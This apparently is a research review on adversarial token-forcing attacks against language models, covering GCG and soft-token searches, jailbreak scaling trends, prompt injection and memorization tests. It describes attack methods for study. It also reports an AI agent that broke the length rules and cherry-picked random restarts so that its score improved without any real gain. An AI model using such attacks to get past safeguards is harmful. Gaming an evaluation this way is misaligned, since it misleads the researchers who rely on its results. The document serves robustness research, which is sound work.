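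The number of inputs tested in a GCG search varies widely between papers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which measures robustness by trying to flip a model's predictions, runs GCG for 10 rounds and tests 128 swaps in each, or 1,280 inputs in total. Bhargava and colleagues ran it for 34 rounds with 768 swaps in each, or about 26,000 inputs. Geiping and colleagues used 500 to 3,000 rounds with 512 swaps in each, or between 256,000 and 1.5 million inputs. A model that withstands the shortest of these searches might well fail in a longer one.

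To compare methods fairly, *Claudini* gives each of them the same number of arithmetic operations, $10^{17}$. It approximates the operations needed to run a model with $N$ parameters on $n$ tokens as $2Nn$, plus another $4Nn$ to compute gradients. Counting only the 25 tokens of input and target, and assuming 512 tested swaps per step, this budget allows about 550 GCG steps on a model with 7 billion parameters and about 1,900 on a model with 2 billion. A fixed budget is reasonable for measuring how much computation an attack needs, but it gives small models a more thorough search. Fixing the number of steps instead would remove that advantage, but the search on the larger model would then use more computation.

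Computation to success, the last of the five scores, has the same problem with units, and it is also undefined for searches that fail. If a tester averages over only the successes, a model that can quickly be forced to produce 5% of the targets but never the rest will look very easy to force. It's better to plot the share of targets solved against the computation spent, which combines this score with the exact-match rate.

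### Early measurements

Bhargava and colleagues made one of the first systematic measurements, using single tokens as targets. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, placed up to ten control tokens in front of each, and looked for control tokens that would make a chosen token the model's next output. For up to three control tokens, they built the prompt backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step and keeping the best one. If that failed, they ran GCG with four control tokens, then six, eight and ten.

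When the target was the actual next token in a Wikipedia passage, the search succeeded in 97.2% of 5,000 cases on Falcon-7B and 98.6% on Llama-7B. On Falcon-40B it succeeded in 97.0% of 500 cases. These targets are easy because the passage already makes them likely. Of the 75 tokens with the highest probability under the model, between 85% and 89% were reachable, depending on the model. When Bhargava and colleagues drew targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary, in 616 cases on Falcon-7B only, the rate dropped to 46%.

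A token's initial probability was a surprisingly poor predictor of how long an input was needed to force it. A few of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely with four or fewer control tokens, while others were not forced even with ten. The model's initial loss on a target is therefore a poor substitute for running the search. For the Wikipedia targets, each additional control token reduced the failure rate by a roughly constant factor, though Bhargava and colleagues did not know whether this would continue beyond the lengths they tested.

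The procedure also gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest successful input. If the search fails with four tokens and succeeds with six, a working input of four tokens may still exist. Longer inputs give the search more positions to adjust, so part of the apparent need for length may come from the search performing poorly on short inputs.

Geiping and colleagues used longer targets in their numbers test. In their main example, 256 control tokens forced a 15-digit number, or about 17 input tokens per digit. They then varied both lengths and found that longer targets needed longer inputs, roughly in proportion. The necessary input length may have grown faster than the target length, but the results were too noisy to tell. Geiping and colleagues also warned that the relationship depends strongly on the quality of the optimizer.

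If the number of input tokens needed isn't proportional to the target's length, a single figure for input tokens per output token is misleading. For example, a model that obeys a five-token request to repeat a text needs 15 input tokens for a ten-token target, a ratio of 1.5, and 105 for a hundred-token target, a ratio of 1.05. The ratio is therefore meaningful only alongside the target length.

Geiping and colleagues also measured success differently from most later work. They generated 50 answers per input and measured how much of the target each one contained. An input that always produces half of the target would score about 50%, as would one that produces the whole target half of the time. An attacker who needs an exact web address could use only the second input.

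Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest. Using ten control tokens to force one random token, Bhargava and colleagues failed more than half of the time. Using fifteen control tokens to force ten random tokens, the best methods in *Claudini* came close to success on most targets for one model. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the earlier control inputs had to work across a passage of fixed text. Still, the 46% figure is weak evidence that Falcon-7B was difficult to control.

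### Testing the search on problems with a known answer

To measure how often a search misses an input that exists, Carlini and colleagues built problems with known solutions.

The researchers began with text fragments from Wikipedia that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for instance, the next word is almost certainly "Obama". But if the text before the name contains an opening bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. For each fragment, the researchers put up to a million different token sequences in front of it and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. The rarest output, with a frequency of about one in a million, became the target. Brute force had already found an input that produced it, so any search given the same number of tokens could in principle succeed.

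The two attacks tested, ARCA and GBDA, had mostly failed against the chat model Vicuna. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many control tokens as the known solution needed, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. These results also confirm that the shortest input a search finds can be much longer than the shortest that exists.

At these rates, a failed search is only weak evidence that no working input exists. Suppose a tester gives a target a 50% chance of having a working input, and ARCA fails to find one. If ARCA misses 89% of solvable cases, the tester should lower that estimate only to 47%. If it missed only 1% of them, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

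Even if the better search failed, that would not prove that the model is robust. Carlini and colleagues could build problems only from solutions that brute force can find, but an input that works might be far rarer than one in a million. There are about $4 \times 10^{67}$ possible 15-token inputs for a vocabulary of 32,000. With the budget in *Claudini*, a GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model tests a few hundred thousand of them. Gradients help choose which inputs to test, but failures on those inputs don't prove that all the others would fail too.

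Another way to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the search is to keep the model the same and make the search easier. Carlini and colleagues did this with images, which are easier to search than text. Mini GPT-4 converts a picture into soft tokens and feeds them to an unmodified Vicuna. Searching over images made the model produce the chosen toxic phrase in every attempt, while searching over text succeeded in at most 8% of attempts.

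*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) found a similar gap in a small experiment. It searched for a 20-token suffix that moves a model's internal activations in a direction associated with German. Searching over soft tokens succeeded 97% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 93% on Qwen3-1.7B, each on 30 prompts, while searching over real tokens did worse. The paper concludes that searching over real tokens is itself a limitation.

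Success with soft tokens shows that the model can produce the output, but not that a suffix of real tokens exists. At least part of the difficulty therefore comes from having to use real tokens. This difficulty still protects a model whose attackers can only type, but the protection may last only until someone finds a better search method.

### One set of models under many optimizers

The main *Claudini* experiment compares search methods on a single model, Qwen-2.5-7B, using 15 control tokens and random targets of ten tokens. The strongest published combination of methods, with its original settings, reached an average loss of 4.02 on targets not used for tuning. An automatic tuning program reduced this to 2.45. AI agents then wrote and tested new methods, and the best ones, from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, reached 0.26 and 0.24.

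For a target with exactly the average loss, these figures correspond to probabilities of about $3 \times 10^{-18}$, $2 \times 10^{-11}$, and between 7% and 9%. The measured ease of forcing Qwen changed by about 16 orders of magnitude while its weights stayed the same. The agents developed the new methods mostly by combining published techniques and adjusting the settings, without any fundamentally new idea. The Claude and Kimi agents arrived separately at the same algorithm. An agent running on GLM 5.1 got no lower than 3.64, and a laboratory that used only that agent would have concluded that Qwen was much harder to force.

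This alone does not refute the first premise, that ease of forcing is a property of the model, because the models could keep the same ranking as searches improve. The appendix of *Claudini* gives results for five models, which lets us check this. The table shows the mean loss per token on new random targets for a few of the methods.

| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
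|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original settings | 4.15 | 3.55 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 7.62 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 5.32 |
| ADC, original settings | 6.63 | 2.57 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 8.62 |
| ADC, tuned | 10.89 | 5.74 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.24 |
| Claude-designed, version 53 | 4.17 | 0.40 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Claude-designed, version 82 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Lowest loss in the appendix | 3.05 | 0.40 | 2.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

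With the original settings, GCG and ADC rank the five models almost identically. Both rank Qwen as the hardest to force and Gemma-2-2B as the easiest, and they differ only on which of Llama 2 and Gemma-7B comes second. Their rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GCG and ADC search in different ways, so such agreement would support the premise. A tester who stopped here could reasonably have reported that Qwen was the most robust of the five.

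With version 82 of the agents' method, Qwen is the easiest model and Llama 2 is the hardest. The rank correlation between this method and GCG is −0.2. Five models are too few for the exact value to mean much, but the change on Qwen, from 7.62 to 0.27, is far larger than the variation between targets. Agreement between two optimizers is therefore weak evidence if both are far from the best possible result.

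Part of the reversal probably arose because the agents tailored their methods to Qwen, testing each new version on it. Tuning ADC, for example, improved its result on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but worsened its results on all four other models. On Llama 2, plain GCG with tuned settings beats every method the agents designed. Nobody knows how far the loss on Llama 2 would fall if agents spent as much effort on it as they did on Qwen.

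Tailoring can't be the whole explanation, because the agents never used Llama 3 while developing their methods, and version 82 still reduced the loss on that model from GCG's 3.55 to 0.77. On Llama 2 the same method did slightly worse than GCG, so something about Llama 2 itself seems to make this type of search harder. Across more than 50 methods and variants, the lowest average loss on Llama 2 is 3.05, which corresponds to a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-14}$ for the whole target.

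In the appendix, Gemma-2-2B is easier to force than Gemma-7B under every method with a result for both. Because Gemma-2-2B is smaller, the fixed budget gave it roughly three times as many search steps. The extra steps may or may not explain the gap, which is large under most methods.

The results suggest that a forcing score depends on the search method and its budget as well as the model. The first premise fails for scores from any single optimizer, since a better optimizer can reverse the models' order. A weaker version may still be true. Taking the lowest loss from many different methods gives a tighter limit for each model, and a gap as large as the one between Llama 2 and Qwen may partly reflect a real difference. But the loss on Qwen looked just as hard to lower before the agents started.

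### Starting from the answer

The GPT-5.5 agent got the lowest loss on Qwen with the repetition shortcut, which starts the search from the target itself. Its loss of 0.04 on new targets means a typical target has a probability of about 67%. When later tried on prompt injection, the same method did worse than a tuned published method.

Comparing models with copying banned measures how hard each one is to force without the easiest method. Banning target tokens from the starting input also doesn't fully prevent copying, because a search can still find those tokens. In the injection experiment, the suffixes often contained the target word.

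Agents also found other ways to improve the number without improving the method. In a separate *Claudini* run against a model that screens for harmful content, a Claude agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and kept those that happened to work best, and started each run from the best suffix of the previous run. The loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03 on the targets it was working on, but the gain did not carry over to new targets. Human researchers can make the same mistakes less openly, for example by reporting the best of several runs and counting the computation for only one.

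### Why vocabularies get in the way

Bhargava and colleagues warned against comparing scores directly between model families, because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They put the vocabulary at about 30,000 tokens for Llama and 65,536 for Falcon, so a uniform guess gives a loss of about 10.3 per token for Llama and 11.1 for Falcon. Ten random tokens carry about 149 bits of information for Llama and 160 for Falcon, so the same $T$ is a slightly bigger task on Falcon. Falcon's control tokens also carry more information, which partly offsets this, but there are more possible replacements to search at each position.

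The targets also differ. A random sequence from one vocabulary may not exist as a sequence of ten tokens in another, so two models from different families are never tested on the same list of targets. Drawing tokens uniformly makes very rare ones as likely to be picked as common ones. Geiping and colleagues found tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary that hardly occur in its training data, left over from how the developers built the tokenizer. A model may be unusually unlikely to produce such tokens, or its output may be strange when they appear in the input. If one vocabulary contains more of them, the score will partly reflect that.

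Testers could instead choose the same text for every model and measure the loss per character. This works for ordinary sentences, but tokenizers split random characters into many short tokens, and the number varies by tokenizer. The cleanest comparisons are between models that share a tokenizer, such as versions of one model before and after safety training.

A search chooses token numbers directly, and the tokens may change when software converts them to text and back. *Claudini* acknowledges that this may affect some of its attack strings. Geiping and colleagues reduced the problem by allowing only tokens made of standard keyboard characters, about 25,000 of Llama 2's 32,000. An input whose tokens change in this way still provides evidence about the model, but an attacker who can only send text can't use it.

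### What a fair comparison would have to fix

*Claudini* already does several things that earlier work did not. It uses new targets for the final test, fixes the input length and the computation, and tries dozens of methods. To rank models and not only optimizers, a test would also have to meet these conditions:

- Every model gets the same effort in tuning the search. Otherwise the model that people studied most will look weakest, as Qwen does.
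- The tester uses several unrelated kinds of search and takes the best result for each target on each model.
- All restarts, random seeds and tuning runs count towards the budget, and the results show how success grows with both operations and search steps.
- The control input is at least as long as the target, since the counting limit would otherwise decide the outcome. The starting tokens are random, and the tester states whether target tokens may appear in the input.
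- Inputs must still work after someone turns them into text and back.
- The report gives the exact-match rate and the spread of losses along with the average, and says how the model chose its output tokens.

Equal tuning is probably the most expensive condition, though it is cheaper than it used to be. Each agent run in *Claudini* used five GPUs and an ordinary subscription, which cost $200 for the Claude agent. A university group could afford to repeat that for a handful of models.

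A tester could also check the search on each model separately, as Carlini and colleagues did on GPT-2. The tester would run the model on many random inputs, pick the rarest outputs, and see whether the search can find an input that produces each one. If the search solves nearly all of these on one model and few on another, its failures on the second model are weak evidence that the model is hard to force. The check is limited because outputs that turn up by chance tend to be closer to ordinary text than random targets are.

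A test that met all these conditions could support a statement such as "none of these methods, given this much computation, forced more than 5% of the targets", but it would not show that the remaining targets cannot be forced.

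## Forcing and model size

Developers often release one design in several sizes, so researchers can check whether forcing gets easier or harder as a model grows. It might get easier because a larger model represents each token with a longer vector, which gives an attacker who can write vectors directly more numbers to adjust. A larger model is also better at following instructions, including ones buried in a strange suffix. But it may learn more from its safety training too, which would make forcing harder. The results so far depend heavily on whether the attacker uses soft tokens or real ones.

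### Forcing with soft tokens

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many output tokens an attacker can dictate by changing the vectors of a few input tokens. Each vector has $d$ numbers. Fort took a context of random tokens and drew a target of $t$ tokens uniformly from the vocabulary. The attacker could add anything of any size to the vectors of the first $a$ tokens, so the changed vectors are soft tokens. An optimizer then used gradients to reduce the token-forcing loss for up to 300 steps, stopping early if greedy decoding produced the target.

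Short targets almost always succeed and very long ones almost always fail. For each value of $a$, Fort fitted a curve to the success rates and read off $t_{\max}$, the target length at which the rate falls to 50%. It grew in proportion to the number of soft tokens:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one soft token can control. Fort also weakened the attack, in some runs by letting the attacker change only a fraction $f$ of the numbers in each vector, and in others by requiring a single change to force $n$ different targets after $n$ different contexts. The results for Pythia-1.4B still fell on one line, $t_{\max} = \kappa f a / n$, so whether the attack succeeds seems to depend on how many numbers the attacker controls for each output token.

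Fort explains this by counting bits. If each number in the vector has $p$ bits, one soft token gives the attacker $dp$ bits to set. One output token, chosen from a vocabulary of $V$, takes $\log_2 V$ bits to specify. The attack resistance $\chi$ is the number of input bits the attacker needs for each output bit:

$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

Pythia-70M belongs to a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying scale. For this model, $d$ is 512 and $p$ is 16, so one soft token has 8,192 bits. The vocabulary has 50,304 entries, or about 15.6 bits per token. One soft token controls 24.2 output tokens, which is 378 bits. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives $\chi = 21.7$.

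| Model | Parameters | Vector size $d$ | Attack multiplier $\kappa$ | Attack resistance $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
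| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Across the Pythia models, $\chi$ stays between 15 and 25 while the parameter count grows 40-fold. Fort calls this remarkably constant and takes it as support for a geometric explanation of adversarial inputs, in which a model is vulnerable when the attacker controls many more input dimensions than there are output dimensions. On this account, larger models are easier to force with soft tokens only because their vectors have more dimensions. TinyStories-33M and Pythia-160M fit this well. They have the same vector size and fairly similar multipliers, though Pythia-160M has almost five times as many parameters.

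The fit is rough, however. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a lower $\kappa$. If $\chi$ had stayed at 16.3, one soft token would have controlled about 160 output tokens on the larger model instead of 105. Fort's two estimates for Pythia-1.4B, from overlapping sets of runs, are 119 and 128, so measurement noise is too small to explain the shortfall. The search could still explain part of it, since every model got the same 300 steps and learning rate, which may suit some sizes better than others.

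Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 are a bigger problem for any rule based on size. They have the same number of parameters, vector size and vocabulary, yet one soft token controls 43 output tokens on Phi-1 and 78 on Phi-1.5. They differ mainly in training data, which was mostly code for Phi-1 and a broader mix for Phi-1.5. Changing the data therefore had a larger effect than doubling the size of Pythia-70M.

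The absolute value of $\chi$ also depends on the convention of counting 16 bits per number, which assumes that the model can use all 16. Fort doubts that it can. Running the same model at 32 bits would double $\chi$ even if the attacker could force the same targets. The ratio is useful for comparing models at the same precision.

Few attackers can write vectors into someone else's model. Fort suggests they might be able to in systems that insert images as vectors, or that insert retrieved documents as vectors instead of text. The attacker's vector may be far from the end of the prompt in such a system, but distance offers little protection. On Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 random tokens between the soft token and the target made no visible difference, and with 2,000 tokens between them, one soft token still controlled about eight tokens of output.

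### What the law implies for real tokens

A real token carries $\log_2 V$ bits regardless of the length of the model's vectors. Replacing $dp$ with $\log_2 V$ in Fort's formula gives $1/\chi$ as the number of output tokens that one real token controls. If $\chi$ is about the same for models of every size, so is the number of real tokens an attacker needs for each output token. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect model size to matter for an attacker who can only type, even though it predicts that larger models are easier to force with soft tokens.

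Fort tried real tokens on Pythia-70M only, so this remains untested. The search started with a random context of 40 tokens and went through the first $a$ positions once, trying every token in the vocabulary at each and keeping the best. Forcing one random token at a success rate of 50% took 11.7 replaced tokens, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. That is about eight input tokens per output token, and also about eight input bits per output bit, since both use the same vocabulary. Soft tokens on this model took 22 input bits per output bit. Fort considers this 2.6-fold gap close for such a simple theory, and suggests that real tokens do better per bit because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

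The figure of eight input tokens per output token depends on the search method as well as on Pythia-70M. The search never went back to change an earlier token, and better optimizers can force outputs with far fewer input tokens. The best methods in *Claudini* came close to forcing ten random tokens with 15 input tokens, or 1.5 per output token, though on a far larger model and with no fixed text in between. The counting limit from the theory of reachable outputs sets the minimum at roughly one. This experiment can't show how much of the large gap between one and eight is due to the model.

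### How much text one vector can carry

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran almost the same experiment to study compression. They put one vector in front of a text and trained it, for up to 5,000 steps, until the frozen model reproduced the text. They counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. This is slightly more lenient than an exact match, since a 792-token text could contain seven errors.

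With one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book or 792 tokens of words drawn at random from a dictionary. Random words are easier than random tokens, because many words span several tokens and a word's first token helps the model predict the next. Even so, producing hundreds of tokens of random words from a single input position shows a high degree of control.

The table gives the longest random-word text that each model reproduced. The last column is the number of bits in the vector, at 16 per number, divided by the number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's total loss on random words. This ratio is similar to $\chi$, but it accounts for random words being partly predictable.

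| Model | Vector size | Tokens of random words reproduced | Input bits per bit of information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 65 | 25 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 72 | 26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 139 | 30 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 141 | 40 |
| Mamba-130M | 768 | 84 | 23 |
| Mamba-370M | 1,024 | 106 | 22 |
| Mamba-790M | 1,536 | 198 | 17 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 288 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 316 | 14 |
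| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 792 | 14 |

Larger models carry more tokens in nearly every case, which agrees with Fort's results. Pythia-2.8B again does no better than Pythia-1.4B, and on book text it does worse, with 128 tokens against 160. This search ran for more than ten times as many steps as Fort's, so the dip is probably due at least partly to the model rather than to stopping the search too early.

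The last column does not support a constant resistance, though, because its values rise with size among the Pythia models, fall among the Mamba models (which use a different design from the transformer), and are the same for the two Llama models. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that the larger Pythia models had too little training for their size. Training does seem to matter a great deal. Among the six tested models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters and a vector size of 2,048, the length of random-word text that a model can reproduce ranges from 116 tokens for OPT-1.3B, released in 2022, to 382 for Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, and the newer models generally do better.

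The number of tokens that can be forced grows in proportion to the number of vectors, as in the law $t_{\max} = \kappa a$. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, which nearly fills its context window, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 from 16. Many different vectors can produce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues started the search from different random vectors, the solutions for a text were often at least as far apart as vectors for unrelated texts, and the midpoint between two solutions usually failed to reproduce the text.

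On the Llama models, a vector adds nearly the same amount of information for books as for random words (about 4,900 and 4,500 bits on Llama-3.1-8B). On the Pythia models, it adds more for random words (about 1,100 bits, against 800 for books, on Pythia-1.4B). A book excerpt can be longer than a sequence of random words because the model predicts part of the excerpt unaided. Results were almost identical for books the models had probably seen in training and for fan fiction published after the models' release. One soft token can therefore make a model produce a whole page it has never seen, so soft tokens are a doubtful test of whether a model has unlearned a text.

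Soft-token forcing therefore mostly measures how much information a model can read from its input vectors. Every model in these two studies can be made to produce dozens of arbitrary tokens from one vector, and wide, well-trained models can be made to produce the most. None of the models had safety training, so the results don't show whether refusal would change the capacity. But a score that rises when a model gets better at reading its input has the same flaw as one that rises when a model gets better at repeating text on request.

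### Forcing with real tokens

For real tokens, comparisons between model sizes give much weaker evidence. The smaller Gemma model in *Claudini* was easier to force than the larger one, but it also got more search steps, and the two come from different generations with different training. The spread among the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters is more informative. Their lowest losses ranged from 0.27 to 3.05, and the lowest for Gemma-2-2B was also 0.27. If size has an effect, differences between families and in how well the search suits each model are large enough to hide it.

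Bhargava and colleagues compared two sizes within one family, Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B, but only on the easy Wikipedia targets, where success rates for both models were near the maximum. In the prompt-injection runs in *Claudini*, the best methods succeeded more often on a 70-billion-parameter model than on an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, but they used ten times the computation on the larger model.

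Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compare model sizes much more cleanly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, although for an easier kind of target. They replaced the output layer of Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with one that chooses between two labels, such as spam and not spam, and trained each model on 20,000 examples of the task. Then they used GCG, the gradient-guided search, to find a ten-token suffix that would flip a correct answer. Forcing a label takes at most one bit of control, compared with around 150 for a random ten-token target. But checking success requires no judge, and the Pythia models span three orders of magnitude, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

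Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack flipped almost every answer of the smallest Pythia model and fewer than 20% of the largest model's. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were just as mixed but varied less. Howe and colleagues conclude that, without safety training, size does not reliably make a model more robust. The attacks ran for only two or ten rounds, with 128 candidates in each. A longer search might have changed how the models ranked, as it did for Qwen in *Claudini*.

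Whether larger models are harder to attack also depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. Larger Pythia models needed more rounds before the attack reached a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number at every size. In both families, however, larger models always took more arithmetic operations to attack, because every round involves running the model. A tester who fixes the number of operations would therefore report that larger Qwen2.5 models resist better, while a tester who fixes the number of rounds would find little difference. The extra operations per round matter to an attacker, but they don't show that a larger model handles strange inputs any better.

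Howe and colleagues found a steady trend only in their one experiment on models with safety training. They attacked the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, by adding suffixes to harmful requests, and another model judged whether the reply answered the request. The attack succeeded less often with each increase in size. They counted only requests that the model refused before the attack, which was nearly all for the largest model but little more than half for the smallest. The smallest model presumably refused the most obviously harmful requests, so counting only those should have made it look more robust than it is. The trend is therefore probably real.

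They attribute it to safety training working better on larger models, and a further experiment supports this. They repeatedly retrained their classifiers on examples from the attack itself. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computation. They were also more robust when the attack string moved from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, where some small models stopped improving. When the string moved to the very start, the training failed at every size. At all sizes, an attacker could keep the success rate at 2% by less than doubling their computation each time the defender doubled theirs. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so it might eventually disappear.

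### Jailbreaks in plain language

Most jailbreakers write ordinary sentences, and their success may depend on how capable the target is compared with the attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models in which one tried to talk the other into answering harmful requests. They first removed the attackers' safety training by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. The attackers then applied four known methods, using tactics such as role-play, persuasion and leading a conversation step by step towards the request. Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests, and a separate model judged the replies. The 29 targets ranged from Llama 2 to the best closed models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3.

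The measure of ability was the score on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Better attackers succeeded more often, and better targets were harder to break, with success dropping quickly once the target's score passed that of the strongest attacker. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores of attacker and target as fractions, the gap is $\delta = \operatorname{logit}(A) - \operatorname{logit}(B)$, where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The median line that Panfilov and colleagues use for forecasting is

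$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{attack success rate}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

When attacker and target have equal scores, $\delta$ is zero and the line gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 0.62, about the highest attacker score in the study, has a $\delta$ of −0.90 against a target that scores 0.80, and a predicted success rate of about 9%.

Four early Llama models (all three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) were much more robust than the curve predicts from their scores, and the forecast excludes them. Panfilov and colleagues think the cause was unusually strict safety training. Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained against attacks. Capability is therefore only a stand-in for whatever makes a target hard to persuade. Companies may also have put more safety work into their more capable models,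 and this design cannot separate the effect of that work from the effect of capability.

The trend also depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. A more capable target is safer against a fixed attacker, such as a person with a certain level of skill, but if attackers improve at the same rate as targets, the predicted success rate stays the same. The targets are much less capable than the models of late 2026, so applying the curve to current systems is extrapolation.

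### Two trends in opposite directions

Larger models are usually easier to force with soft tokens, but more capable models, which are often larger, are usually harder to break with plain-language jailbreaks. One vector can force more than twice as many random tokens from Llama-3.1-8B as from Llama-3.2-1B, so a tester who used this to measure vulnerability would rank the larger model as more vulnerable. For most recent models, the curve from Panfilov and colleagues would give the opposite ranking.

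This removes one possible defence of forcing as a risk measure, that it might track risk by coincidence because both vary with model size. The correlation would run in the wrong direction for soft tokens, and there is no clear trend with size for real tokens. The best evidence on size, from Howe and colleagues, suggests that what matters is how a model of a given size responds to safety training, which random targets are designed to leave out.

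The jailbreak trend also has exceptions. Howe and colleagues cite work by Anil and colleagues on filling a long prompt with examples of bad behavior. This attack often succeeds more on larger models because they learn better from examples in the prompt. Fort cites a study by Wang and colleagues, which argued that larger models are easier to jailbreak because they follow instructions better. Both attacks exploit a useful skill, as the repetition shortcut does in token forcing. It is reasonable to expect ease of forcing to correlate more with the success of this kind of attack than with the success of persuasion, but none of these studies measured both on the same models.

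*Claudini* also tested two of the Llama models that resisted persuasion unusually well. Using the best method for each model, Llama 2 7B was the hardest of the five models to force, while Llama 3 8B was among the easiest. Two models are very little evidence, but even though these two are similar in size and come from the same developer, their resistance to persuasion would not have predicted which was harder to force.

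## Forcing text that the model has stored and text that it has not

No model has stored a random target, so when a search forces one, the text must have come from the search. The source of meaningful text is less obvious. Suppose a search makes a model print a stranger's home address. The model may have stored the address in its weights during training, or the address may be in its context, for example in a hidden system prompt or an uploaded file. The searcher may instead have already known the address, used it as the target, and adjusted the control input until the model produced it. The output looks the same in all three cases, but the third isn't a leak, because nobody learns anything new.

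Geiping and colleagues forced a Llama 2 chat model to output web addresses. One belonged to a video that the training data probably included, and another was new to the model. The attack worked on both, so forcing a model to output an address is no evidence that the model had stored it.

### Compression as a test of memory

One way to rule out the control input as the source is to make it too short to hold the text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this idea into a score. For a model $M$ and a text $y$, they define the adversarial compression ratio as

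$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest input that makes the model produce $y$ exactly under greedy decoding, and the bars count tokens. A text from the training data counts as memorized if its ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set to 1. In their best-known example, a four-token input produces "To be or not to be, that is the question", which is 12 tokens long. The ratio is therefore at least 3, since a shorter input may exist.

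Their procedure runs GCG, the gradient-guided search, on an input of five tokens. If GCG succeeds, they try again with one token fewer. If it fails, they add five tokens and allow more steps. On models below 7 billion parameters, the procedure takes a few minutes for text that compresses easily and up to about ten hours for text that doesn't.

On Pythia-1.4B, 47 of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1. As controls, Schwarzschild and colleagues used news sentences published after the model's training and 100 random sequences of 3 to 17 tokens. None of the controls had a ratio above 1.

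The counting limit made the result for the random sequences almost certain, since with Pythia's vocabulary, inputs shorter than the target can reach at most about one random target in 50,000. This limit also makes the ratio informative. A search cannot compress arbitrary text, so if a text does compress, the model must already have favored it over nearly all other sequences of that length.

But a model also assigns high probability to fluent sentences that it has never seen. Suppose it gives each token of a new 20-token sentence a probability of 1 in 16. The sentence then carries 80 bits of information, while six freely chosen tokens can carry about 94. By this count, a six-token input could produce the sentence, giving a ratio above 3 even though the model has not memorized it. This makes the news sentences the more important control, but their failure to compress may partly reflect the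 limits of GCG. A better optimizer could find shorter inputs for new text too, and some of that text would then count as memorized under the threshold of 1.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used GCG to make Llama 2 13B output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. A 22-token input was enough to force the 23-token remark, an output-to-input ratio of 1.05. For comparison, they tried a famous hockey quotation that the model has almost certainly seen many times, and the ratio was only 1.21.

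The counterexample isn't quite conclusive. In 11 of 16 runs with the original code, inputs that the code marked as successful failed to reproduce the target when the model generated text. Cooper and colleagues therefore required a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token instead. That threshold doesn't guarantee an exact match under greedy decoding, since a 23-token text that just meets it has a total probability of only about 9%. The input for Brunson's remark also contained several words from the remark, which the compression ratio doesn't penalize. Even the four-token input for the line from *Hamlet* includes the line's opening words.

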